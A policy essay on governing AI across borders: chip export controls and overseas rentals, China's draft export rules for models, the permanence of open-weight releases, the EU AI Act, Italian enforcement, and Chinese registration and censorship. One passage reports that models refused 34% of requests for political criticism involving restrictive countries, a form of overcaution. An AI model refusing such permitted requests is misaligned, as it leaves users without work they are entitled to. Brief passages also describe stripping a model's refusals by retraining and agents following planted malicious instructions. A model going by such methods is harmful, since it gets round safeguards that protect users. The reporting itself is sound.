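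American policy on this is inconsistent. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100 and more memory. Washington cannot control a chip once it is in Beijing, but a data-centre operator in Malaysia can cut off a tenant within minutes. If the purpose is to keep some control, renting out chips is safer than selling them, and an official who approves H200 sales to a Chinese company will find it hard to explain why the same company may not rent H200s abroad.

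The sovereignty objection is that the building, operator and electricity are Malaysian, the customer is Chinese, and Malaysian law allows the contract, so the United States has no basis in territory or nationality for regulating it. The United States might argue that a Chinese military model trained in Johor would substantially affect American security, but the rule also covers a Chinese bank's computing.

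European governments made a similar objection in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that possessing them did not put a European firm under American jurisdiction. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the measures that November.

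Washington can answer that sellers may set their own terms and nobody has to buy American chips. This argument is persuasive for chips sold after 19 November 2026, since buyers know the conditions. It is much weaker for a company that bought its servers in 2024 under different rules, or acquired them second-hand and never dealt with an American. A fifth-freedom flight needs consent only from the countries it serves, but here the country that supplied the equipment must consent as well as Malaysia.

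China rejects such claims and has threatened companies that comply with them. After American officials warned companies in May 2025 against using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the measure might be breaking Chinese law. Beijing objected again in July 2026, when Congress moved to add three more export controls to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A Malaysian operator with Chinese investors could face penalties from both the United States and China.

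### How host governments responded

The Southeast Asian governments most affected have not defended their right to decide who uses their data centres. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described the chips as strategic assets and said that operators should comply with the US rules, but he asked Washington to clarify those on licences and on services to third parties. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) also reports his complaint that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips and "cannot simply accuse".

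On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's ministry had its investment agency tell data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) shows why the ministry did not resist. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and American companies were its largest foreign investors, with about RM60 billion compared with China's RM38 billion.

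Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links to the country to get round other countries' export controls, and that it was exploring "trusted access" for its own firms. This suggests that it wants an exemption rather than an end to the rule. Singapore has also complained that American investigators did little to help its inquiry into false declarations over server purchases. Thailand promised to examine data centres more closely, while Indonesia asked its industry what the rule would cost.

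The United States depends on host governments' help for inspections. When the FBI wanted to trace Megaspeed's chips in Indonesia, Indonesian officials raided the company's office and found server racks without the chips. Garekar reports that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their trade more broadly. Host governments can therefore still decide whether to enforce the controls, but those that refuse could lose access to the next generation of chips. European firms were in a stronger position in 1982, since several already held the technology they needed.

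### Early effects

Reports of trouble at Chinese AI companies appeared within a week of the rule taking effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) describes delays to flagship models at DeepSeek and Z.ai, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, normally puts out a major release about every six months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

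Moonshot's estimate is good evidence that rented chips abroad mattered to Chinese developers, which supports the argument that the old controls leaked. It is weaker evidence about the new rule, because Moonshot was describing a complete loss of access, whereas the rule allows small rentals and licences and lets existing customers keep their machines until February. American developers were also blocking distillation, and both reports attribute the delays to the two measures together. A model that was behind schedule in November had probably run into difficulties before the 19th.

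In Malaysia, the controls have affected finance first. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project thought that up to half of the capacity operators had signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. Some of it might not have been built even without the controls, because the manager said operators reserved electricity well ahead of demand to secure the price. Data centres that host social media and online shopping are less at risk, since their customers do not need thousands of advanced chips.

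## What can states control once a model's weights can be downloaded?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can get them back. A state can act before publication, and afterwards it can regulate its own agencies and companies or restrict the chips that large models need. Chip controls can delay a Chinese developer's next model, but they don't remove the copies of earlier models that people abroad have already downloaded.

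### Why a release is permanent

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a family of models called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it about a day later because they had skipped a required safety test. Other people had already copied the weights under a licence that allowed sharing, and they put them back online, so even the developer's quick withdrawal did not remove the models from circulation.

A government would face the same problem. It could order Hugging Face, the American platform where most developers publish open-weight models, to delete one, but copies would remain on private machines, file-sharing networks and foreign platforms such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Each copy works as well as the original and runs without a connection to the developer. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours only because every query went to machines it controlled.

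Developers also lose control over how a published model behaves. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals depend on the weights, so a user who downloads the weights can retrain the model to comply. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If someone found a flaw in an open-weight model's safeguards, the developer could publish a corrected version, but people who wanted to exploit the flaw could keep using the old one.

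Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, counted four Chinese models among the five best in August. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

### What a downloader still needs

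Large models need a lot of hardware, which gives the United States some influence over Chinese models that foreign companies have lawfully downloaded. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) takes up two terabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an operator needs at least 25 H100s just to hold the model. A Malaysian company can copy the weights without asking anyone, but since November it has needed an American licence to import advanced chips. This kind of control doesn't work on small models, because one with 8 billion parameters can run on a good laptop.

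The operator also needs engineers who can split the model across many machines, keep it running and add safeguards. Most businesses would rather pay a cloud company to do this, and BOFIT explains that Chinese developers hope to earn money from such cloud and support services. Many users of open-weight models therefore still depend on a provider, whose government can regulate it. Unlike users of a closed model, they can move to another provider offering the same model.

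A downloader also has no right to the next version. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes openness as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the company can use to ones that anyone can download. A company can choose a different point on it for each release. Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 but kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. The Chinese government may also intervene. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

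China has a strong reason to keep publishing model weights. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* argues that China cannot match American hardware, so it releases models for developers around the world to improve. If that is the main reason, the risk that foreign users lose access to new releases will grow as China's chip shortage eases.

### Announcement No. 48

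In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts (商务部, 2026). Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology. The ministries invited comments on the draft until 15 November.

In the same announcement, the ministries imposed a registration duty that took effect immediately. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on a Commerce Ministry website, and exports already under way must be registered too. Exporters must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect, and the draft's licence requirements do not apply before then. The announcement contains no procedure for refusing a registration, so for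 now the ministries have mainly gained information.

An exporter must register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The Commerce Ministry can add other cases by notice. The rule on foreign control covers deals like the attempted sale of Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, describes the deal. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed in December to buy it for $2–2.5 billion. Beijing prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The sale could have given an American company the technology without any model weights crossing the Chinese border.

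#### The tests for a restricted model

Under the draft, a large model becomes a restricted technology if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the world's top ten.

The first number is the same as in the American AI Diffusion Rule, and it is high by the standards of Chinese developers. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the limit. At V3's efficiency, a developer with 10,000 H100s would need almost a year to reach the limit.

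Anyone with the file can count a model's parameters, but a developer can stay just below the 2 trillion threshold. Only the developer knows for certain how much computing the training took. The ranking test covers efficient models that fall below both thresholds, but its result depends on who does the ranking. A model can also drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones, so a company planning a multi-year foreign contract could find this test hard to apply.

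Other parts of the draft depend on data and use. A model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, would be a prohibited export whatever its size, and one trained on "important data", the next category down, would be restricted. An agent would be restricted if, for example, it could reliably divide a task into 20 or more steps, and prohibited if it were mainly used in defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The ministries also want to prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code.

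#### Service, installation and publication

In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua (2026) reported a Commerce Ministry spokesperson's explanation of how the draft would apply to companies selling AI abroad. The controls would cover restricted technology that moves from inside China to a foreign country. A provider would need no licence to let customers use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which their own software sends queries), because the customers receive no technology. Small versions that run on a customer's own device would also be outside the controls. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would be an export, but a Chinese company doing so on its own foreign cloud would get an automatic licence.

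The ministries exempt technology already in the public domain. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business magazine Caixin (财新), notes that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 expects the rules to have no real effect on their published versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, also has public weights. ERNIE 5.0 is closed and above the size limit, so Baidu could serve foreign customers from China without a licence but would need one to install the model on their machines.

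An automatic licence requires a company to tell the government before it publishes a model, which is the last moment when the government can stop the release. Officials who wanted fewer open models could make the licence discretionary without changing any of the tests. In 2000, after years of trying to control encryption software that people had already posted online, the United States adopted a lighter version of this arrangement, under which developers could publish encryption source code freely if they notified the government by the time they did so.

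#### DeepSeek and MiniMax

On 22 October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster published 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, which explained the draft to readers who feared that China was closing its doors. It reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration and then published models and licensed them abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, described this as clearance, which overstates it, because the two companies had registered under the interim duty and the licence requirements were still a draft. People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out.

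The episode shows that companies can register and publish within six days. It is weak evidence of how officials would treat a more sensitive case, because the government chose which successes to announce and had a strong incentive to reassure the market. The account omitted the models' names.

### Controlling transfer or controlling use

If a hospital in Nairobi sends a question to a closed Chinese model hosted in Hangzhou, nothing has been exported under the Chinese draft. If it sends the same question to Fable 5 in Virginia, it receives what Washington's June order treated as an export, a theory that Mayer Brown calls novel. If the hospital wanted to run either model on its own servers, the rules would be different. China would require a licence if its model met one of the three tests. The United States removed model weights from its control list in November, so it would have to impose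 a new restriction, as it did by letter in June.

The Chinese approach protects the technology and the companies that own it. The provider keeps the weights, earns money from foreign customers and can cut them off later. But the approach does little to prevent misuse, even though the Commerce Ministry gives that as one of its main reasons for the controls. A criminal who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers needs the model's answers, not its weights. The ministry's exclusion for online services mentions only restricted models, so a service built to write malicious code might still fall into the prohibited category.

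The American order would have kept foreign criminals from using Fable to hack, but it would also have kept foreign hospitals and banks from using it to defend themselves. Such a restriction works only as long as nobody can download a similar model. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2. According to China AI Dispatch's *The Daily Driver*, users of one public comparison site rated its code second only to Fable 5's. That ranking does not measure hacking ability, and GLM-5.2 may well have been much weaker than Fable at hacking. But foreign programmers who had just lost Fable could replace it with a model that no government could switch off.

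Both approaches have gaps. A foreigner can get round a ban on use by borrowing an American's account or going through a reseller. Under the Chinese draft, a company could arguably avoid the licence requirement by training its model abroad, on rented chips in Johor for example, because the technology might then never leave China. The American rule of November restricts such rentals, which unintentionally helps to close this gap in China's controls.

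Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on a stronger model's answers, weakens both approaches. It can take little data if the student is already good. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions trained an open Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. Most of the student's knowledge came from Qwen's original training, and the 1,000 examples mainly taught it to reason at length.

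Companies have done this on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. They needed only ordinary customer access, so a ban on foreign use would not stop them unless Anthropic could also recognise false accounts. China's draft does not address the problem, because a foreign company that trains on ERNIE 5.0's answers has received only a service. Baidu could forbid this in its terms and block the account, but the government would have no transfer to license.

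Developers can make distillation harder by limiting the number of queries, looking for suspicious patterns of use and showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. They can't do any of this once the weights are published. Anyone who downloads a model can query it without limit and see the probability it gives to every possible next word, which teaches a student model more than the text alone. DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model explicitly allows distillation.

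### American measures against Chinese open models

US restrictions on Chinese models have mostly applied to government use. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices in January 2025, and several other states and federal agencies followed. The defence act that Trump signed that December required the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its financial backer, High-Flyer, from its systems, with some exceptions.

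These bans have a clear purpose for the app, because DeepSeek stores users' conversations in China. The case for banning downloaded weights is weaker. An American company that runs DeepSeek on its own servers sends nothing to China, so the remaining concerns are about the model itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the weights on its own machines and reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives more often than the American models did. A company could reduce these risks by testing and retraining the model, though it could not be sure of finding a deliberately hidden fault.

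A bill that Senator Josh Hawley proposed in January 2025 would have gone much further, banning imports of AI technology developed in China, with prison terms of up to 20 years. A court could have read "import" to include downloading weights, but the bill has not become law. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that the administration was considering whether to bar Americans from DeepSeek's services, but no general ban followed that year. The Biden administration had also considered restricting all open weights, including American ones. Its telecommunications agency concluded in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks.

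A general ban on Chinese weights would be hard to enforce because a company can rename and retrain a model, and customers who see only an app can't easily identify the model behind it. A ban would also hurt American companies that use these models. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on the Chinese model Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. The administration's July 2025 AI plan instead encouraged American developers to publish strong open models, to give people around the world an alternative to Chinese ones.

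### Apertus, a public alternative

Switzerland has used public money to build an open model. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus on 2 September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of the data was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which commercial developers have little reason to cover well.

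Most open-weight developers publish a finished model but not the training data or methods. The Apertus team also released its training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the data, so other countries can check what went into the model or repeat the work. The telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus on its own Swiss servers, and a hospital or canton with a few suitable chips can run it independently, so no foreign government can withdraw it.

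Apertus is much weaker than the best commercial models. Its developers compared its performance with Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. Training the larger version took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of China's proposed limit. Apertus may be good enough for translating or summarising official documents, but a bank defending itself against the latest attack tools would need something better. Switzerland also still depended on foreign suppliers, because the team trained the model on Nvidia chips in the Alps supercomputer. The Diffusion Rule had left Switzerland out of its group of favoured countries.

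The Swiss developers cannot recall their model any more than Microsoft could recall WizardLM-2. If somebody asks them to delete personal data that the model has memorised, they cannot change the copies that others have downloaded. Instead, they offer a filter that removes such data from the model's answers, and they ask users to download an updated one every six months.

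## What may a country demand of a foreign model that serves its people?

A government that cannot recall a published model can still set conditions for companies that offer AI to its residents. No general rule of international law obliges a state to admit a foreign online service, so the limits on those conditions come mostly from treaties it has joined. Some trade agreements stop a state from demanding a company's source code. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to restrict what people say and read only by law, and only where this is necessary for an aim such as national security or public order. Vietnam has joined the covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

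### Five kinds of demand

The mildest demand is that a foreign company obey the laws that apply to everyone, such as those on privacy, fraud and consumer protection. The company can launch its model without prior approval and answers for any harm afterwards.

Duties of disclosure and testing go further, and may require a company to label AI-generated images, publish information about its training data or test a model for dangerous abilities. Governments sometimes attach stronger powers to such duties. India's rules of February 2026 require prominent labels on AI-generated content. They also cut the time platforms have to remove material flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), a report by the American advocacy group Freedom House.

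A state can also require registration before release, which lets officials examine a service and delay it. A ban on government use stops one large customer from using a service but leaves everyone else free to use it. Texas, Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. The strongest measure is to block a service for the whole population.

### The European Union's AI Act

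The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies mainly on disclosure and testing. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, the Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is. It also applies to foreign providers and users of an AI system if people in the EU use the system's output. An Indian company that uses AI to rank job applicants for a German employer therefore falls under the Act even if it never sells its software in Europe.

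Read literally, the second test might also apply to an American analyst if a colleague forwards her AI-written report to Paris. The Act's preamble narrows the test to output intended for use in the EU. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army can use a foreign model that meets none of the Act's requirements.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the strictest duties because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. It also added a ban on some sexual images.

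| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
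| Ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Safety and oversight duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Indian recruitment company therefore has few duties under the Act for another year, while the maker of a general chatbot already has several. The recruitment company also has a reason to launch early, because the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly.

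Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export controls. A strong model can fall below this threshold, as DeepSeek's V3 did, but the European Commission can still add such a model to the class. A developer must notify the Commission when its model crosses the threshold, but does not need permission to release it.

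The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and since July it has also been the only supervisor of chatbots whose makers developed the underlying model. It can order a chatbot's maker to explain its system and give access to it, inspect business premises, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of noncompliance. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so it has little track record.

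Companies can also respond by withholding their models. In July 2024 Meta decided not to release its next open image-processing models in the EU, citing Europe's unpredictable regulation. Europeans could still get copies that others had posted, but businesses there had no licence to use them.

### Italy against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT before the AI Act existed, using the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. PPC Land recounts that ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, had no EU establishment at the time. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about this, and did not check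 users' ages.

OpenAI itself blocked Italian users. It restored the service on 28 April after adding a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. The Garante obtained these changes in four weeks from a company that had no office in Italy but wanted Italian customers.

In late 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

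The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator of the country where a company has its main EU establishment. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by an Italian law firm, explains that Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier breaches, but the court held that the whole case should have passed to Ireland. Irish officials may now take up the same allegations.

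DeepSeek was much less cooperative with the Garante in January 2025. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the authority asked two DeepSeek companies for information on 28 January. They answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU privacy law did not apply to them, and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores.

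The Garante rejected the jurisdictional argument because people in Italy could use the service, and the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It found that DeepSeek had not explained its data processing or the legal grounds for it, published its privacy policy only in English, had no representative in the EU, and stored the data in China without the required safeguards. On 30 January it ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

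On the day of the order, the app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. The Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to handle the data but had not ordered internet providers to block the site. Italy's competition authority later had more success with a narrower demand. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and closed it after the company promised better warnings.

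The Rome judgment leaves the Garante in an awkward position. It can act alone against a company with no EU establishment, such as DeepSeek in 2025, but has little to seize if the company ignores it. If the company opens an office in Dublin, it has assets in the EU that can be seized, but the power to act passes mostly to the Irish regulator.

### Registration in China

China requires public AI services to register before release. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA's unofficial translation) have applied since 15 August 2023 to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company or university that uses a model only internally.

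The April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment for every public service. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase is vague enough to cover almost any general-purpose chatbot.

A company files its algorithm with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its generative service with the regulator's provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing". Officials examine the service before accepting the filing, so in practice it is a request for permission rather than a notification.

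The technical standard behind the examination requires a company to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, test the model on at least 1,000 of them and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

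The standard tells companies that build on another company's model to choose one that has completed filing. This affects foreign firms such as Apple, whose assistant can pass questions to ChatGPT outside China. According to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC), Apple won approval in July to launch its AI features in China using Alibaba's Qwen model and Baidu's search engine.

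Chinese developers have registered in large numbers with little trouble. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports 796 registered services by the end of February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists another 192 in the May and July announcements. The regulator said in July that it had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first stage of a campaign.

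None of the leading American chatbots is open to the Chinese public. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 requires the Cyberspace Administration to have other agencies take "technical measures", which the accounting firm PwC reads as a legal basis for blocking. The registration rules are one obstacle, and another is that OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

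### Political conditions

Article 4 of the Chinese measures requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that, among other things, incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025) found that rules in China and Vietnam required chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article by Freedom House researchers, adds that the requirement applies to both foreign and domestic developers. A foreign company that wants to serve the Vietnamese public therefore has to censor its model or stay out. The finding predates Vietnam's first general AI law, which took effect in March 2026.

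Freedom House described what the rules require, so evidence of what models do has to come from elsewhere. HRIC asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping and to explain what happened on 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. The model avoided both questions and suggested another subject, but it gave a detailed evaluation of Donald Trump. This was a small test by a campaign group, though anyone with access to the model can repeat it. In November 2025 the research group Gazzetta found that DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about Chinese labour organising than ChatGPT or Gemini and suppressed more of it, which suggests deliberate restriction rather than a lack of information.

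Censorship also affects users outside the country that demands it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so users in Kenya or Brazil get the same evasions unless somebody retrains the model. American models may have a related fault. HRIC describes a July study in which Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten leading models from China and elsewhere. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for more permissive countries. The refusal rates alone cannot show whether the models learned this caution from their training data or developers added it.

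### Enforcing rules against an absent provider

When a foreign company has no local office, a regulator can rely first on the company's wish to keep its customers, as the Garante did with OpenAI. DeepSeek told Italy that EU law did not apply to it, but a few weeks later it cooperated with South Korea's privacy regulator. After the regulator objected, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025, appointed a local representative and revised its privacy policy. Downloads resumed in April.

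Many laws therefore require a foreign company to appoint a contact for the regulator. Under the AI Act, a foreign developer of a general-purpose model must name a representative in the EU, who keeps its documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the office why. Developers of open models are exempt unless the model is among the most powerful.

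Fines are less reliable. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI a total of about €90 million for collecting photographs of their residents. Clearview has no EU office and denies that European law applies to it. The Dutch regulator complained in 2024 that the earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour.

Regulators can usually do more by acting through companies within their reach than by pursuing a foreign developer. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged them to consider removing it. The AI Act also places duties on importers, distributors and businesses that use AI systems. A German hospital that adopts a Chinese diagnostic tool will answer to German inspectors, much as an Indonesian bank answers to its own regulator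 for its choice of cloud provider. This approach works less well when private individuals use a foreign model, because the Act exempts them from its duties on users.

### How well blocking works

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT gave researchers an unusual chance to study a sudden block in a democracy. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around blocks also rose, so many of the programmers had probably regained access. The most common such tool, a virtual private network (VPN), makes a user appear to be in another country.

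People can evade a national rule on a large scale even when companies cooperate. Australia barred children under 16 from major social media platforms in December 2025, and the platforms deleted about 5 million accounts. Vesteinsson cites an early survey in which 85% of children under 16 said they still used social media.

Governments can block more thoroughly if they control the network. Vesteinsson and Baker write that Russia failed to block the messaging service Telegram in 2018, but a law passed the next year led to new filtering technology, and by 2022 its blocks on foreign platforms were much more effective. China's filters can now identify particular VPNs, according to leaked documents that HRIC describes. Iran went furthest in 2026, when it cut most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days during the war with the United States and Israel. These states did not build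 their systems to regulate AI, but a government that built one for that purpose would also gain the power to censor everything else.

The value of a block that some people can evade depends on its purpose. The Garante wanted to stop DeepSeek from collecting ordinary Italians' data, so removing the app from the stores achieved part of its aim even though some people kept using the website. But a government that wants to keep a hacking tool from criminals gains little by stopping casual users, because the criminals are the most willing to use a VPN.

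### Local rules and foreign certificates

The Chicago Convention, like the safety clauses in air services agreements, subjects visiting aircraft to local rules but recognises their home country's certificates. Article 11 requires the visited state to apply its rules on entry, departure and flight to all member states' aircraft regardless of nationality. Article 33 requires it to accept the country of registration's certificates and licences, provided that country's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum standards.

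An American court enforced Article 33 after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979. The US regulator grounded American DC-10s and barred foreign ones. European authorities soon cleared their own aircraft to fly, but the United States kept them out until July. In a case brought by British Caledonian and other airlines, a federal appeals court held in 1981 that the ban had broken the convention. To reject the foreign certificates, the regulator had to show that the countries that issued them did not meet the minimum standards, and could not rely merely on its disagreement with the certificates.

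Recognition also depends on trust. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, Britain and the EU closed their airspace to the plane a day before American regulators grounded it.

AI has no equivalent of Article 33, because governments have not agreed on minimum standards or on which state should certify a model. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but issues no certificate that other states must accept. The AI Act does let foreign bodies assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. Within the EU, the one-stop-shop works a little like Article 33, since the other member states leave most decisions to one regulator. It also has the weakness of shipping's flags of convenience, because a company can choose its regulator by choosing where to open its office.

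Governments could more easily recognise one another's tests of hacking ability or jailbreak resistance than one another's rules on speech. A model that helps people break into hospital computers is dangerous in every country, but no foreign laboratory could certify that a chatbot upholds Core Socialist Values, and European governments would not want to accept such a certificate. A state could therefore accept foreign safety tests and still apply its own law to what a model tells its citizens, as Indonesia accepts a French airworthiness certificate and still directs the aircraft's approach to Jakarta.

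## Does keeping data and computers at home give a country control?

A government can require a company to keep data, or the computers that process it, inside the country, where its own inspectors, courts and police can reach them. But the company may also have to obey another government, and the machines may run on software and chips that only foreigners supply. Keeping data at home gives the local government more power over it, but usually doesn't reduce the power other governments have over it.

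### Four kinds of rule

"Data localisation" covers rules that differ greatly in how much they restrict. The mildest require a company to keep a copy of its data at home but let it send the data anywhere. Under India's company accounting rules, for example, a firm may keep its electronic books abroad but must back them up every day on servers in India. It could therefore use an American AI model in Virginia to analyse its ledgers.

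Since July 2025, Russia has barred companies from using a foreign database to record, organise, store or update personal data as they collect it from Russian citizens. Companies can send the data abroad afterwards, but they must first notify the regulator, which can object. A foreign chatbot that asks Russians for their names therefore needs a database in Russia. In 2016, a Russian court ordered LinkedIn blocked under an earlier version of this law.

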